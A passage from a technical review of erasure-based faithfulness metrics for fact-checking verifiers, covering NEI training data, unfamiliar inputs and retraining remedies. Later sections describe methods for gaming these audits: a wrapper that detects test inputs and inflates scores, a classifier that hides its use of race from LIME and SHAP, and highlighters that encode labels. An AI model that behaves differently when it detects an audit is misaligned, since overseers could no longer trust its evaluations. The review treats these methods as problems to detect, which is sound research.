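Another version trained the model to give complete passages similar internal representations and to separate them from incomplete ones. It was usually less effective, but it worked better for ALBERT on FEVER, raising the model's SufficientFacts score to 70.8. The largest gain for a single model across the three datasets was 16.8 points, for BERT on HoVer, although the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 17.8. The largest gain on the ordinary tests was 2.6 points.

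The method corrected BERT's verdict on the *Unison* claim to NEI, but even the improved models scored only about 70 on FEVER's SufficientFacts cases. One reason may be that a deletion becomes an NEI example only if the two other models detect that evidence is missing, so the deletions they miss never enter the training data as NEI.

### Where the NEI examples come from

FEVER's NEI claims have no marked evidence, so anyone training a three-label verifier must choose some text to accompany them. Thorne and colleagues tried a random Wikipedia sentence and a sentence from the page that best matched the claim. When they gave their stronger model the marked evidence for supported and refuted claims, its accuracy was 88.0% with random sentences and 80.8% with related ones. But the full system, which had to find its own evidence, did better with related sentences (32.6%) than with random ones (23.5%),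 counting a supported or refuted verdict as correct only if the system also found the right evidence.

The model trained with random sentences had learned to associate NEI with off-topic evidence. When the full system retrieved sentences that were on topic but did not settle the claim, the model often returned "supported" or "refuted".

Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, tested this problem systematically with a procedure called NEI-CAP. They used SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims that experts wrote to be checked against research abstracts. They kept the supported and refuted examples comparable and changed only the evidence that accompanied the NEI claims. The main types were:

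- a placeholder, which is blank or a fixed phrase indicating that there is no evidence
- random text about something else
- a near-miss, which a search program selects for its word overlap with the claim
- text from an abstract cited for the claim, but not the part that settles it.

A fifth type used sentences from predictable positions in a document. Qiu and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, on each type separately and tested it on all of them. They also trained it on three mixtures: an easy one of placeholders, random text and predictable positions; a hard one of near-misses and cited text; and a balanced one of all five types. The table shows F1 for the NEI label, where 1 is perfect.

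| NEI examples in training | Placeholder test | Random-text test | Near-miss test | Cited-text test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random text | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.294 |
| Near-miss | 0.725 | 0.676 | 0.675 | 0.561 |
| Cited text | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.508 | 0.578 |
| Easy mixture | 0.989 | 0.960 | 0.379 | 0.273 |
| Hard mixture | 0.754 | 0.694 | 0.662 | 0.652 |
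| Balanced mixture | 0.903 | 0.901 | 0.802 | 0.803 |

The verifier trained on placeholders recognised NEI perfectly when the evidence was a placeholder and never when it was a related passage. RoBERTa and SciBERT, a version of BERT for scientific text, gave the same result in all five training runs. Training on the balanced mixture gave the best results on related passages, but scores were still about 0.10 higher on the easy tests than on the hard ones.

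Some of the supposedly insufficient passages might have settled their claims, so two people checked 250 near-miss and cited passages and found that 223 were insufficient. On 54 difficult ones that Qiu and colleagues had kept out of training, the DeBERTa trained on placeholders never returned NEI, while the one trained on the balanced mixture did so for 91.5%.

On those 54 passages, the placeholder-trained verifier assigned average probabilities of 0.540 to "supported", 0.448 to "refuted" and 0.013 to NEI. Qiu and colleagues call this high-confidence misclassification, which is only partly right. The verifier gave almost no probability to NEI, the correct answer, but like the uninformed two-label verifier, it split the rest almost evenly between the two wrong ones. Its verdict was "supported" for 87% of the passages, and an average probability of only 0.540 for that label means that most of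 those verdicts were not confident.

Qwen2.5-7B, a larger language model, learned the same shortcut. Before further training, it recognised 96.3% of the 54 insufficient passages, partly because it returned NEI too often in general. After training with placeholders, it recognised 1.1%. When trained on the balanced mixture instead, it recognised 85.6% and became much better at identifying refuted claims.

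The evidence for FEVER itself is weaker. Qiu and colleagues tested only simple classifiers, based on word counts and similar features, on a subset of the data, and they did not have people check the insufficient passages. Classifiers trained on placeholders again had an NEI score of 1.000 on placeholders and 0.000 on near-misses. Early neural-model results from Thorne and colleagues add some support, but they concern random sentences rather than placeholders.

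Qiu and colleagues deleted one necessary fact from the evidence for a HoVer claim about the competitions in which Brett Herron's rugby team plays. A placeholder-trained model still gave "supported" a probability of 0.981. If "supported" was also the model's original verdict, the deleted fact's comprehensiveness was at most 0.019, however important the fact was.

### What this could do to an erasure score

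These results suggest that comprehensiveness depends partly on how researchers built a verifier's NEI examples. This is an inference, because neither Atanasova and colleagues nor Qiu and colleagues calculated ERASER's scores. The table compares two verifiers that are equally confident about a claim given the full article, but one learned NEI from placeholders and the other from near-misses. The probabilities for "supported" are invented, based loosely on the pattern above.

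| Evidence | Placeholder-trained verifier | Near-miss-trained verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Full article | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Article without the rationale | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| None | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The same rationale has a comprehensiveness of 0.41 for the first verifier and 0.85 for the second. Both may have relied on it equally when given the full article. They differ in whether they correctly classify a related article without the rationale as insufficient evidence.

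Normalisation widens the gap. Deleting all the evidence but keeping the claim lowers the probability by 0.94 for the first verifier and 0.90 for the second, so the normalised scores are 0.44 and 0.94. The blank input is a poor reference point for the placeholder-trained verifier because that verifier learned to label blank evidence NEI.

The same habit could hide claim-only cues. A verifier might return "refuted" for any claim containing "did not", but return NEI whenever the evidence is blank. Blanking the evidence for the Magic Johnson claim would then remove nearly all the probability of "refuted" and suggest that the evidence had been decisive. Replacing the evidence with a passage about the Lakers that doesn't settle the claim would leave the verdict unchanged and expose the cue. A related passage of this kind is therefore a useful second baseline beside the blank one.

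The placeholder-trained DeBERTa may also have learned a shortcut based on length, that short evidence means NEI. Qiu and colleagues tested insufficient passages, averaging only 24 tokens, from the same document as the real evidence. DeBERTa classified 89.8% of these as NEI, but none of the 54 harder passages, which came from a group averaging about 217 tokens. RoBERTa classified 52.6% of the short passages as NEI and SciBERT none, so the three models did not all learn the same rule.

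A verifier that had learned such a rule would distort both erasure tests. Deleting most of an article would push the verdict towards NEI and raise comprehensiveness, whichever words were deleted. Keeping only a short rationale would also push the verdict towards NEI, making sufficiency look worse even if the rationale was a complete proof.

Comparing attribution methods on one verifier avoids some of these problems, since the verifier's training is the same for every method. Others remain because one method may delete a complete sentence while another removes scattered words, and the verifier may have learned to associate only one kind of leftover text with NEI. A direct check would be to train the same model on several kinds of NEI evidence, keep the rationales fixed and compare the scores.

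## Does confidence fall because evidence is missing or because the input looks unfamiliar?

Confidence can fall for either reason, and a comprehensiveness or sufficiency score does not separate the two. A verifier trained only on complete articles has never processed one with half its words missing. Such a text is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the training data, so the verifier's response may have little to do with the evidence that remains. The main remedy is to train the verifier on partly erased texts as well as whole ones. On FEVER, this training lowered LIME's comprehensiveness by about a third, but it may also have taught the verifier to guess verdicts from the claim.

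The best-known demonstration of the problem is in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where Hooker, Erhan and colleagues trained a classifier that labelled 76.68% of ordinary test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the useful information, but the original classifier could not use it.

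Hooker and colleagues conclude that without retraining, nobody can tell whether performance fell because the deleted features were informative or because the input no longer resembled the training data. The same doubt applies to the Joan Crawford claim. If a deletion reduces "Crawford married four times" to "Crawford times" and the probability of "supported" drops by 0.55, the broken text could account for part of that drop.

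In ERASER's tests on FEVER, deleting the words LIME highlighted lowered the verifier's confidence far more than deleting randomly highlighted words, so broken text alone seems unlikely to explain LIME's comprehensiveness score. The comparison is not conclusive, because LIME chooses words by testing deletions. It could pick words whose removal lowers confidence for reasons unrelated to evidence, and random deletion would rarely remove those words.

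### A reply, and a stronger argument

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, share the worry but reject this way of putting it. In their view, when a trained model's weights are fixed, the change in input is unambiguously what changed the output. Asking how the model would have responded if erased texts had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

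They are right about the cause, but a reader of a highlight also wants to know why the deletion had its effect. Hase and colleagues accept that this calls for a better argument against unfamiliar inputs, and theirs has four premises:

1. People expect an explanation of a model's decision to reflect how the model learned, from its training data, to treat words as evidence for or against that decision.
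2. They do not expect it to depend on the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, or on the model prior, meaning the tendencies that the designers' choices give the model before it learns from the data.
3. The seed and the prior affect a model's output on any input, but on unfamiliar inputs there are no training data to constrain their influence.
4. Erasure scores use the model's output on unfamiliar inputs.

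The scores therefore partly reflect things that readers do not expect. Hase and colleagues call such scores "socially misaligned". They take the term from Jacovi and Goldberg, who use it for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect.

Their example is a BERT model that learns from a sentiment dictionary to label single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with the mask token, BERT's symbol for a hidden word. Every word in the dictionary then produces the same input, a lone mask token. The model never saw this input in training, so its output depends largely on the prior and on other training settings. Suppose two training runs differ only in their seed, and both models give "brilliant" a probability of 0.98 for positive. If the first model gives the mask token 0.50 and the second gives it 0.90, the word's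 comprehensiveness is 0.48 in the first and 0.08 in the second, even though both models treat the word itself identically (the numbers are invented).

The example is extreme because the deletion removes the whole input. A claim verifier still has the claim and usually most of the article, and its training data cover such inputs, so the seed and prior should have less influence. Their influence should be greater for sufficiency, which can remove 95% of the article or more, than for comprehensiveness when the highlights are short.

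The first two premises are about readers, and Hase and colleagues support them with a description of a typical person who has heard the standard account of these explanations, not with a survey. Some readers may want something else. An engineer whose verifier often receives badly extracted web pages would want to know how it reacts to missing words, even if it would have reacted differently with another seed. But the premises seem right for a highlight that accompanies a verdict on a complete article.

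The argument also predicts that training on erased texts should make scores vary less from seed to seed. Hase and colleagues trained ten models for each condition, but their results don't settle whether this happens. Their margins of error combine variation between seeds with variation between test examples. After the extra training, the margins for LIME's comprehensiveness narrowed on all six of their datasets, but the scores shrank too. The margin for LIME's sufficiency on FEVER widened.

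### Five ways to remove a word

A score also depends on what "removing" a word means. Hase and colleagues compared five methods:

| Method | What replaces the word |
|---|---|
| Attention mask | Nothing; the word keeps its place, but the model cannot draw on it |
| Mask token | BERT's symbol for a hidden word |
| Slicing out | Nothing; the remaining words close the gap |
| Zero vector | A row of zeros in place of the numbers that represent the word |
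| Marginalisation | Likely words from a language model, with the predictions averaged |

They trained BERT and RoBERTa on two datasets, SNLI (sentence pairs) and SST-2 (short movie-review texts), with ten seeds each. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy. Every method removed the same tokens, so a method that preserved more accuracy presumably produced more familiar inputs.

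The attention mask and the mask token performed best. The better of the two beat the third-best method by a maximum of 1.6 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. Zero vectors did up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token for BERT on SST-2. Slicing out, which is how ERASER removes words, did up to 4.72 points worse than the attention mask for RoBERTa on SST-2. ERASER's scores may therefore partly measure how models react when the gaps left by removed words are closed up.

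Marginalisation was regularly more than 10 points behind the best method, but the comparison was unfair to it. For the other four methods, Hase and colleagues made ten random deletions per example and took the majority verdict, but marginalisation was so slow that they made only one. Majority voting should raise accuracy by itself, so the lack of it probably explains some of the gap.

No removal method has become standard in other fields either. For example, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) compares attention masking with three ways of painting over parts of breast MRI scans.

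### Filling the gap with likely words

Marginalisation is the most ambitious of the five methods because it is meant to keep every altered text natural. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) introduced it for text in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* and illustrated it with the review "It's also, clearly, great fun." Their classifier gave the review a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding symbol lowered this to 0.890, so the comma seemed to matter.

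Instead of leaving a gap, they asked BERT which words could fill it and how likely each one was. The probability of verdict y without word i is then a weighted average:

p(y | x without i) = Σ p(w | x without i) × p(y | x with w in place of i)

The sum covers the candidate words w. If "not" replaces the comma, the positive probability drops to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a likelihood of only 0.002, so that result has little weight in the sum. BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 tokens, and Kim and colleagues saved time by ignoring candidates with a likelihood below 0.00001.

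To test the resulting importance scores, they replaced the highest-scoring words in 700 SST-2 sentences with words sampled from BERT and measured the area under the probability curve, where lower is better. Marginalisation scored 0.497, against 0.528 for zeros and 0.517 for an unknown-word symbol.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) reproduced this result in *Double Trouble* and then changed the test. Marginalisation was still the best of four methods when the test replaced words with BERT's suggestions. When the test deleted words instead, marginalisation was the worst, and the best was a method that scores each word by deleting it. Each test favoured the method that removed words the same way the test did. Pham and colleagues note that comprehensiveness and sufficiency have the same bias in principle, which supports the suspicion that LIME's lead in ERASER came partly from its use of deletions.

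Pham and colleagues also found a fault in the method. In "hot air balloons", BERT gives "hot" a likelihood of 0.9997, so the average prediction is almost the same as the original and "hot" scores near zero. Such words score near zero however the classifier uses them. In three trials, Pham and colleagues replaced the classifier's final weights with random ones, and the scores stayed near zero.

This fault would matter in fact-checking, where names are often predictable from their context. In the Rodney King evidence, a language model would almost always restore "Angeles" after "Los", so the word would seem unimportant even if the verdict depended on matching the two county names. A language model given the claim might also copy the missing fact from it.

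Unpredictable words cause a different problem. If the language model replaces "four" in "Crawford married four times" with "two" or "three", the probability of "supported" falls because the altered article now contradicts the claim. That is a sensible test of whether the verifier uses the number, but it does not show what happens when the number is missing and the correct verdict is NEI.

The method also suits single words better than whole highlights. Kim and colleagues stopped their test after replacing 20% of the tokens, because BERT's suggestions get worse as more of the text is replaced. A sufficiency test that keeps only 5% of the article would require the language model to write the other 95%, and generated replacement text has other problems too.

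### Training the verifier on erased texts

Hase and colleagues instead make erased texts familiar to the model. Their procedure, counterfactual training, repeats these steps for each batch of training examples:

1. Keep every example in its original form.
2. Make a copy of each and choose at random whether the copy will keep 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens.
3. Pick the tokens to keep at random and remove the rest, usually with an attention mask.
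4. Give the copy the same label as the original.
5. Train the model on the originals and the copies together.

For BERT on SNLI, this raised accuracy on erased inputs by up to 22.9 percentage points. It also removed most of the differences between the removal methods, though marginalisation was too slow to include. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points across the six datasets.

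The copies only roughly resemble the inputs of an erasure test, because they lose random tokens, whereas a test removes either the tokens that an attribution method ranked highest or all the others. Matching those inputs exactly would require running the attribution method throughout training, which Hase and colleagues estimate could take up to 1,000 times as many runs of the model. They briefly tried using real highlights in the last round of training, and the scores were sometimes close to those of ordinary models.

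The amounts removed also differ. The training copies keep 5% to 50% of their tokens, which matches the sufficiency test, but the comprehensiveness test in this study removes only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%. The model trains on whole articles and on articles missing at least half their tokens, but not on articles missing only 10%. Articles with a small loss fall between the two and are probably familiar enough, though the accuracy tests started at 20%.

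Hase and colleagues used ERASER's two-label version of FEVER and measured the scores on 500 test claims. The table gives scores in percentage points with 95% margins of error, so 33.86 corresponds to 0.3386 on ERASER's scale.

| | Standard BERT | Counterfactually trained BERT |
|---|---|---|
| LIME comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 33.86 ± 3.43 | 22.06 ± 2.36 |
| LIME sufficiency (lower is better) | −0.24 ± 0.50 | 0.39 ± 0.96 |
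| Integrated gradients comprehensiveness | 17.81 ± 2.47 | 13.69 ± 1.71 |
| Integrated gradients sufficiency | 9.72 ± 1.80 | 4.99 ± 1.40 |
| Accuracy on whole articles | 89.66 ± 0.76 | 89.72 ± 0.76 |

LIME's comprehensiveness fell by 11.80 points, far more than the margins of error, while accuracy stayed the same. Its sufficiency hardly changed because LIME's highlights already preserved the standard verifier's confidence almost perfectly. Integrated gradients became less comprehensive but more sufficient. After the training, deleting either method's highlights therefore lowered the verifier's confidence less, and so did deleting everything except the integrated gradients highlights.

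Hase and colleagues think standard models get better scores because it is easier to find sets of tokens that push the probability for an unfamiliar input towards 0 or 1. They argue that it would be a mistake to choose a standard model because it looks easier to explain, since its advantage comes from unintended behaviour.

By the reasoning Hase and colleagues use against Hooker's version of the objection, the counterfactually trained verifier is a different model and may use evidence differently. Its lower score therefore doesn't show that a third of the standard verifier's score came from unfamiliar inputs. For example, training with missing words could make a verifier better at finding a second sentence that supports the claim. Deleting the first sentence would then reduce its confidence less, and the lower score would correctly describe how the new verifier uses evidence.

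### Does the training teach guessing from the claim?

The design suggests another reason for the lower scores. Erased copies keep their original labels, and Hase and colleagues never erase the claim, because it determines how the model should process the article. Together, these choices may reward the verifier for guessing the verdict from the claim's wording, though their experiments did not test this.

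The evidence for the Crawford claim is "Crawford married four times". If each word is one token, all four words remain in about one in 16 copies that keep half the article's tokens, and in about one in 625 that keep a fifth. Averaged over the four amounts, roughly one copy in 60 contains the complete phrase. Unless the article repeats the fact elsewhere, nearly all the other copies contain no proof but are still labeled "supported". The verifier can only reduce its training error on them by using fragments of evidence, the more common label or the many claim-only cues in FEVER.

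Hase and colleagues anticipated a related objection, that an erased text might deserve a new label. They reply that an ideal model would account for the missing words and give a suitably uncertain prediction based on the rest. This is a good defence for movie reviews, where a few remaining words are still weak evidence of the reviewer's opinion. For claims, it confuses guessing the original label with judging what the remaining text shows. If 83% of claims containing "did not" are refuted, then 0.83 is a well-calibrated guess at the original label when the evidence is gone. But a fact-checker needs the judgement, and the right answer there is NEI. FEVER's two-label version lacks that label, and the training encourages the guess.

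Suppose both verifiers give the Magic Johnson claim a 0.97 probability of "refuted" when they have the full article (again, the numbers are invented). Deleting the decisive words lowers the probability to 0.55 in the standard verifier and 0.85 in the counterfactually trained one, so comprehensiveness is 0.42 for the first and 0.12 for the second. The second verifier may rely on cues in the claim only when evidence is missing, in which case its score understates how much the evidence mattered to the original verdict. Or it may also rely on those cues when the article is complete, and the lower score would then be accurate. The unchanged accuracy on FEVER does not distinguish between these explanations, because the test claims contain the same cues as the training claims.

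Results from the other datasets fit the inference. In four of the six, part of the input was never erased.

| Dataset | Part never erased | LIME comprehensiveness, standard → counterfactual | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Claim | 33.86 → 22.06 | 35% |
| BoolQ | Question | 52.02 → 36.25 | 30% |
| Evidence Inference | Question | 47.60 → 33.97 | 29% |
| MultiRC | Question | 39.75 → 28.57 | 28% |
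| SST-2 | None | 52.42 → 45.75 | 13% |
| SNLI | None | 82.18 → 75.34 | 8% |

The score fell by 28% to 35% on the four datasets where the model could always rely on a claim or question, and by 8% to 13% on the two where it could not. But those four datasets also have much longer texts, averaging about 120 to 480 tokens in training, compared with fewer than 25 for the other two. Longer texts contain more duplicate evidence for a model to learn to use, which would produce the same pattern.

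Blanking the evidence while keeping the claim would help distinguish these explanations. If counterfactual training taught the verifier to predict verdicts from claims alone, it should be more confident than the standard verifier in its original verdicts when the evidence is blanked. If it also relies on the claim when the article is complete, it should do worse on Schuster and colleagues' symmetric pairs. A three-label version of the training could also mark an erased copy NEI whenever the evidence needed for the verdict is gone, as Atanasova and colleagues did for shorter deletions. This would make erased texts familiar without rewarding verdicts based only on the claim.

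### Masking at every level

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) developed the remedy further in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. During fine-tuning, they leave half of each batch whole and mask tokens in the other half, choosing a masking rate between 0% and 100% for each example. This covers the light deletions that counterfactual training leaves out. They fine-tuned RoBERTa this way on 16 datasets and found no overall loss of performance on whole texts.

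Madsen and colleagues checked in two ways whether masked inputs look familiar to a model. First, they masked every token, which leaves only the length of the text. A sensible model should then do at least as well as always choosing the most common label. Ordinary RoBERTa models did worse, a clear sign of trouble with unfamiliar inputs, while models with masked fine-tuning reached this level. Second, they used a statistical test to compare a model's internal activations on a test input with its activations on randomly masked validation texts. Inputs with their most important tokens masked passed consistently only after masked fine-tuning. Madsen and colleagues point out that such a test can detect unfamiliar inputs but can never prove that an input is familiar.

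Masking the claim as well as the evidence would give a claim verifier some training cases where the claim offers no clue, and the verifier would learn to return its default label for them. This would encourage guessing from the claim less than counterfactual training does. It would still encourage some guessing, because some copies would lose the evidence but keep the claim's telling words and the original label.

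Both training methods produce a new verifier, so a team that used them to audit a verifier it had already deployed would learn about the new one instead. This problem does not arise if a team deploys the verifier it trained this way, as Madsen and colleagues recommend.

More recent work moves masking to pretraining. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built Steerling-8B, a language model pretrained to fill in masked tokens. They count an explanation as faithful only if the model's training covered the kinds of altered input that the explanation relies on. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This pretraining should not teach a model to guess verdicts from claims, because filling in missing words does not attach a verdict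 to an incomplete article. Anyone who then trained the model on FEVER would still have to choose the right label for an article without its evidence.

### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues' solution is to train new models on data from which features have been deleted. Their procedure, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), uses one attribution method to score every feature in the training and test sets, and deletes the highest-scoring share from each example. It then trains new models from scratch on the reduced training set and measures their accuracy on the reduced test set. A large fall in accuracy means the method found informative features. To allow for chance, they trained five models for each attribution method and amount of deletion, and compared the results with random deletion.

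They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. A deliberately bad ranking put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they deleted those features, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they started deleting the informative features. When they ran ROAR on photographs, plain gradients and integrated gradients were no better than random at finding the most informative pixels.

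ROAR can show that deleting tokens has removed information. Pham and colleagues used it on SST-2, where BERT's accuracy was 92.66% on whole texts. After they deleted the 10% of tokens that one simple method ranked highest, the retrained models averaged 74.59%. Those models had been trained on texts with similar gaps, so unfamiliar input cannot easily explain the drop. Short reviews evidently contain less redundant information than photographs, and deleting one or two words can remove most of what matters.

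ROAR has weaknesses as a test of highlighted evidence, however. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that it evaluates a different model from the one that produced the importance scores. Duplicate evidence can also hide a passage's importance. If an article supports the claim about Akshay Kumar in two sentences, a retrained verifier can learn to use whichever one remains. A later version by Madsen and other colleagues reduces this problem by recalculating the importance scores after each round of deletions.

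Deletions can also reveal the correct label. An attribution method chooses different words for different verdicts, so a retrained model can learn to predict the verdict from which words are missing, much as Yu and colleagues' selector could encode a label in its choice of words. Accuracy then stays high, which makes a good attribution method look bad. On FEVER, cues in the claim that predict the verdict without evidence would have the same effect. Because ROAR deletes the most useful evidence from every training example, it would push the retrained verifier even harder than counterfactual training does towards guessing from the claim alone.

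ROAR evaluates attribution methods in general. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) notes that retraining does not directly assess the original explanation for a specific case, so an editor cannot use it to check whether one highlight is faithful. Critics also doubt the general rankings, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias related to how blurry an importance map is. EVAL-X also tests something other than the verifier, because it trains a separate model only for evaluation.

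It is hard to tell which remedy gives the most accurate scores because nobody knows the true importance of each word. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) worked around this by adding increasing amounts of random noise to a good set of importance scores and checking whether each test ranked the noisier versions lower, as it should. Their own remedy fine-tunes a copy of the model on randomly masked inputs, then deletes only part of each highlight, never more than was masked during training.

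On images, unfamiliar inputs seriously harmed the deletion test's accuracy. The table shows how well the test recovered the known order for one explanation method, Grad-CAM, on two image datasets. Signs are reversed so that 1 means the correct order and −1 means the exact opposite.

| Test | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain erasure | −0.81 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.99 | −0.63 |
| F-Fidelity | 0.60 | 1.00 |

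ROAR ranked the noisier explanations higher on both datasets, so retraining made matters worse than plain erasure. For text, Zheng and colleagues tested an LSTM on SST-2 and BoolQ, leaving out ROAR. Plain erasure already recovered the correct order almost perfectly on both, and their remedy had nothing to add. (One BoolQ figure has the opposite sign, but it contradicts the others in the same table and is probably a misprint.)

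Unfamiliar inputs may therefore distort the size of a comprehensiveness score without changing which of two explanations for the same model scores higher, at least when one is a noisier version of the other. Real attribution methods differ by more than noise. LIME and integrated gradients select words by different criteria, and LIME's lead in comprehensiveness on FEVER shrank from 16 points to 8 after counterfactual training.

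## Can a score rise without a better explanation?

A score can rise without a better explanation. On FEVER, Hsia and colleagues raised the comprehensiveness of random highlights from 0.04 to 0.91 while hardly changing the verifier's verdicts. They did this by deliberately making the verifier respond differently to texts with parts erased. Researchers can also inflate scores unintentionally when they choose highlights, or train a verifier, to do well on the tests.

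### A verifier that recognises the test

The partly erased texts in the two tests look different enough from whole articles for a second model to recognise them. Hsia and colleagues put the verifier inside a wrapper that works in four steps:

1. A detector decides whether the input is whole, contains only a rationale, or has had its rationale removed.
2. If the input is whole, the wrapper returns the verifier's usual probabilities.
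3. If only the rationale is there, the wrapper raises the confidence in the verdict, which improves sufficiency.
4. If the rationale is missing, the wrapper lowers the confidence in the original verdict, which improves comprehensiveness.

In the last two steps the wrapper receives only the altered text, so it has to estimate the original verdict. It can run the underlying verifier on the altered text and use the result as its estimate. This estimate is most reliable when the highlight had little effect on the verdict, so the scores of poor highlights are the easiest to inflate.

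Take the Magic Johnson verifier, which returns "refuted" because the claim contains "did not". The probabilities of "refuted" in this table are invented.

| Input | Verifier alone | Verifier in the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and whole article | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Claim and rationale only | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Claim and article without the rationale | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.01 | 0.97 |
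| Sufficiency | 0.02 | −0.03 |

The verifier ignores the evidence in both columns. With the wrapper, however, the difference between the two scores is 1, the highest possible value.

The real results on FEVER were nearly as extreme:

| Highlights | Comprehensiveness before | Comprehensiveness after |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Random | 0.04 | 0.91 |

The detector was correct about 91% to 93% of the time, and the verifier's F1 changed only slightly. Some change is expected, because a whole article can get the wrong verdict if the detector mistakes it for an erased one.

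An auditor could catch this wrapper by also scoring random highlights. If those reach 0.91, the verifier is reacting to the deletion itself. The auditor could also check the verdicts after deletion. With only two labels, an average comprehensiveness of 0.91 means that the opposite verdict received an average probability of at least 0.91, so deleting a few random words turned confident support into confident refutation, or the reverse. This second check would be weaker for a verifier with an NEI label, because a wrapper could move the probability there, which would look like a correct response to missing evidence.

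In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) study the explanations that language models write for their own answers. They call a faithfulness measure gameable to a certain level if a model can reach that level with explanations that are statistically unrelated to what influenced it. One earlier measure checked only whether an explanation mentioned an influential word, so a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question. Random highlights are also unrelated to what influenced the verdict, so by the same standard comprehensiveness on FEVER is gameable to at least 0.91.

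Hsia and colleagues changed the score while keeping the explanations the same, but an older attack changed the explanations themselves. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built a classifier that used only race to predict whether defendants would reoffend. They then trained a detector to tell the defendants' real records from altered copies, made much as LIME makes them. Real records went to the racist classifier, and suspected copies went to a harmless one that used a feature unrelated to race. Slack and colleagues report that neither LIME nor SHAP then flagged race as important, because both learn about a model mostly from altered copies.

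The two attacks could interfere with each other in a claim verifier. LIME's trial deletions might trigger the wrapper's detector and change the highlights, so LIME would have to run on the underlying verifier to keep them the same.

### Hiding the verdict in the highlight

The wrapper works because the tests rely on the verifier's own confidence. EVAL-X instead uses a separate evaluator, trained to predict the correct label from texts with random words masked. A highlight scores well if the evaluator can predict the label from the highlighted words. Because the evaluator was trained on partly masked texts, unfamiliar input should be less of a problem than in ERASER's tests.

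EVAL-X is also meant to catch selectors that encode the label in their choice of words, for example by highlighting a full stop in every positive text and a comma in every negative one. Its evaluator should not be able to infer the label from this punctuation, because random masking leaves full stops and commas in both kinds of text. In an experiment in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, a reviewer complained of a "really cloudy" beer with "lots of sediment", but a label-encoding selector highlighted only ". looks", "no" and "no".

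Hsia and colleagues found that a simple method that encodes the label can inflate EVAL-X scores arbitrarily. This is possible because a highlighter can read the whole text and predict the label before it selects any words. It can then score well by selecting words that the evaluator already associates with that label.

There are at least two ways to find highlights that lead the evaluator to the known verdict. A highlighter could use a fixed list of words for each verdict. For example, if the evaluator has learned to connect "only" with "refuted", the highlighter could mark "only" whenever the verdict is "refuted". Or it could try many highlights on the evaluator and keep the one that gives the known verdict the highest probability. Either way, the verdict determines the highlight, and the highlighted words need not have influenced the verifier.

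### Searching for the highest score

Nobody has to tamper with a verifier to get better scores from it. Hase and colleagues searched directly for the highlights that scored best, treating comprehensiveness and sufficiency as separate targets. Their random search tries many random highlights and keeps the best. Parallel local search starts from several random highlights, makes small changes to each and keeps the changes that help. On FEVER, with ordinary verifiers, comprehensiveness in percentage points was:

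| Method | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|
| Parallel local search | 37.72 |
| LIME | 33.86 |
| Random search | 32.47 |

Local search beat LIME by 3.86 points, slightly more than LIME's margin of error of 3.43. Random search came within 1.39 points of LIME, although it isn't based on any idea of what makes a word important.

These results have two opposite interpretations. If a good explanation means one with high comprehensiveness, then the highlight with the highest score is the best explanation by definition, and search is a better way to find it. But if blind trial and error does almost as well as LIME, a high score may be too easy to get.

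The two interpretations lead to different conclusions when the best-scoring highlight looks absurd. Suppose that deleting "married" and "four" from the Joan Crawford article lowers the probability of "supported" from 0.90 to 0.50, while deleting two commas and half of her name lowers it to 0.30 (the numbers are invented). A search for the best score will select the commas and the half-name because deleting them causes the larger drop. Under the first interpretation, this selection is correct because the verifier depends on them. Under the second, the probability fell because the verifier handles broken text badly, and the deleted pieces had little to do with its verdict on the whole article.

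Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, make the case for searching. They ask why anyone who accepts these scores as a measure of quality would use a method that does not maximise them. Their own method, a beam search, builds a ranking from the most important word down. At each step it tries every remaining word in the next position and keeps the 100 best partial rankings. It maximises comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaged over every possible highlight length. They tested it with RoBERTa on SST, whose review sentences average 19 words:

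| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Plain gradients | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

The search took 4.37 seconds, slightly less than LIME's 4.75. Keeping only one partial ranking took 0.38 seconds and still beat LIME on both scores.

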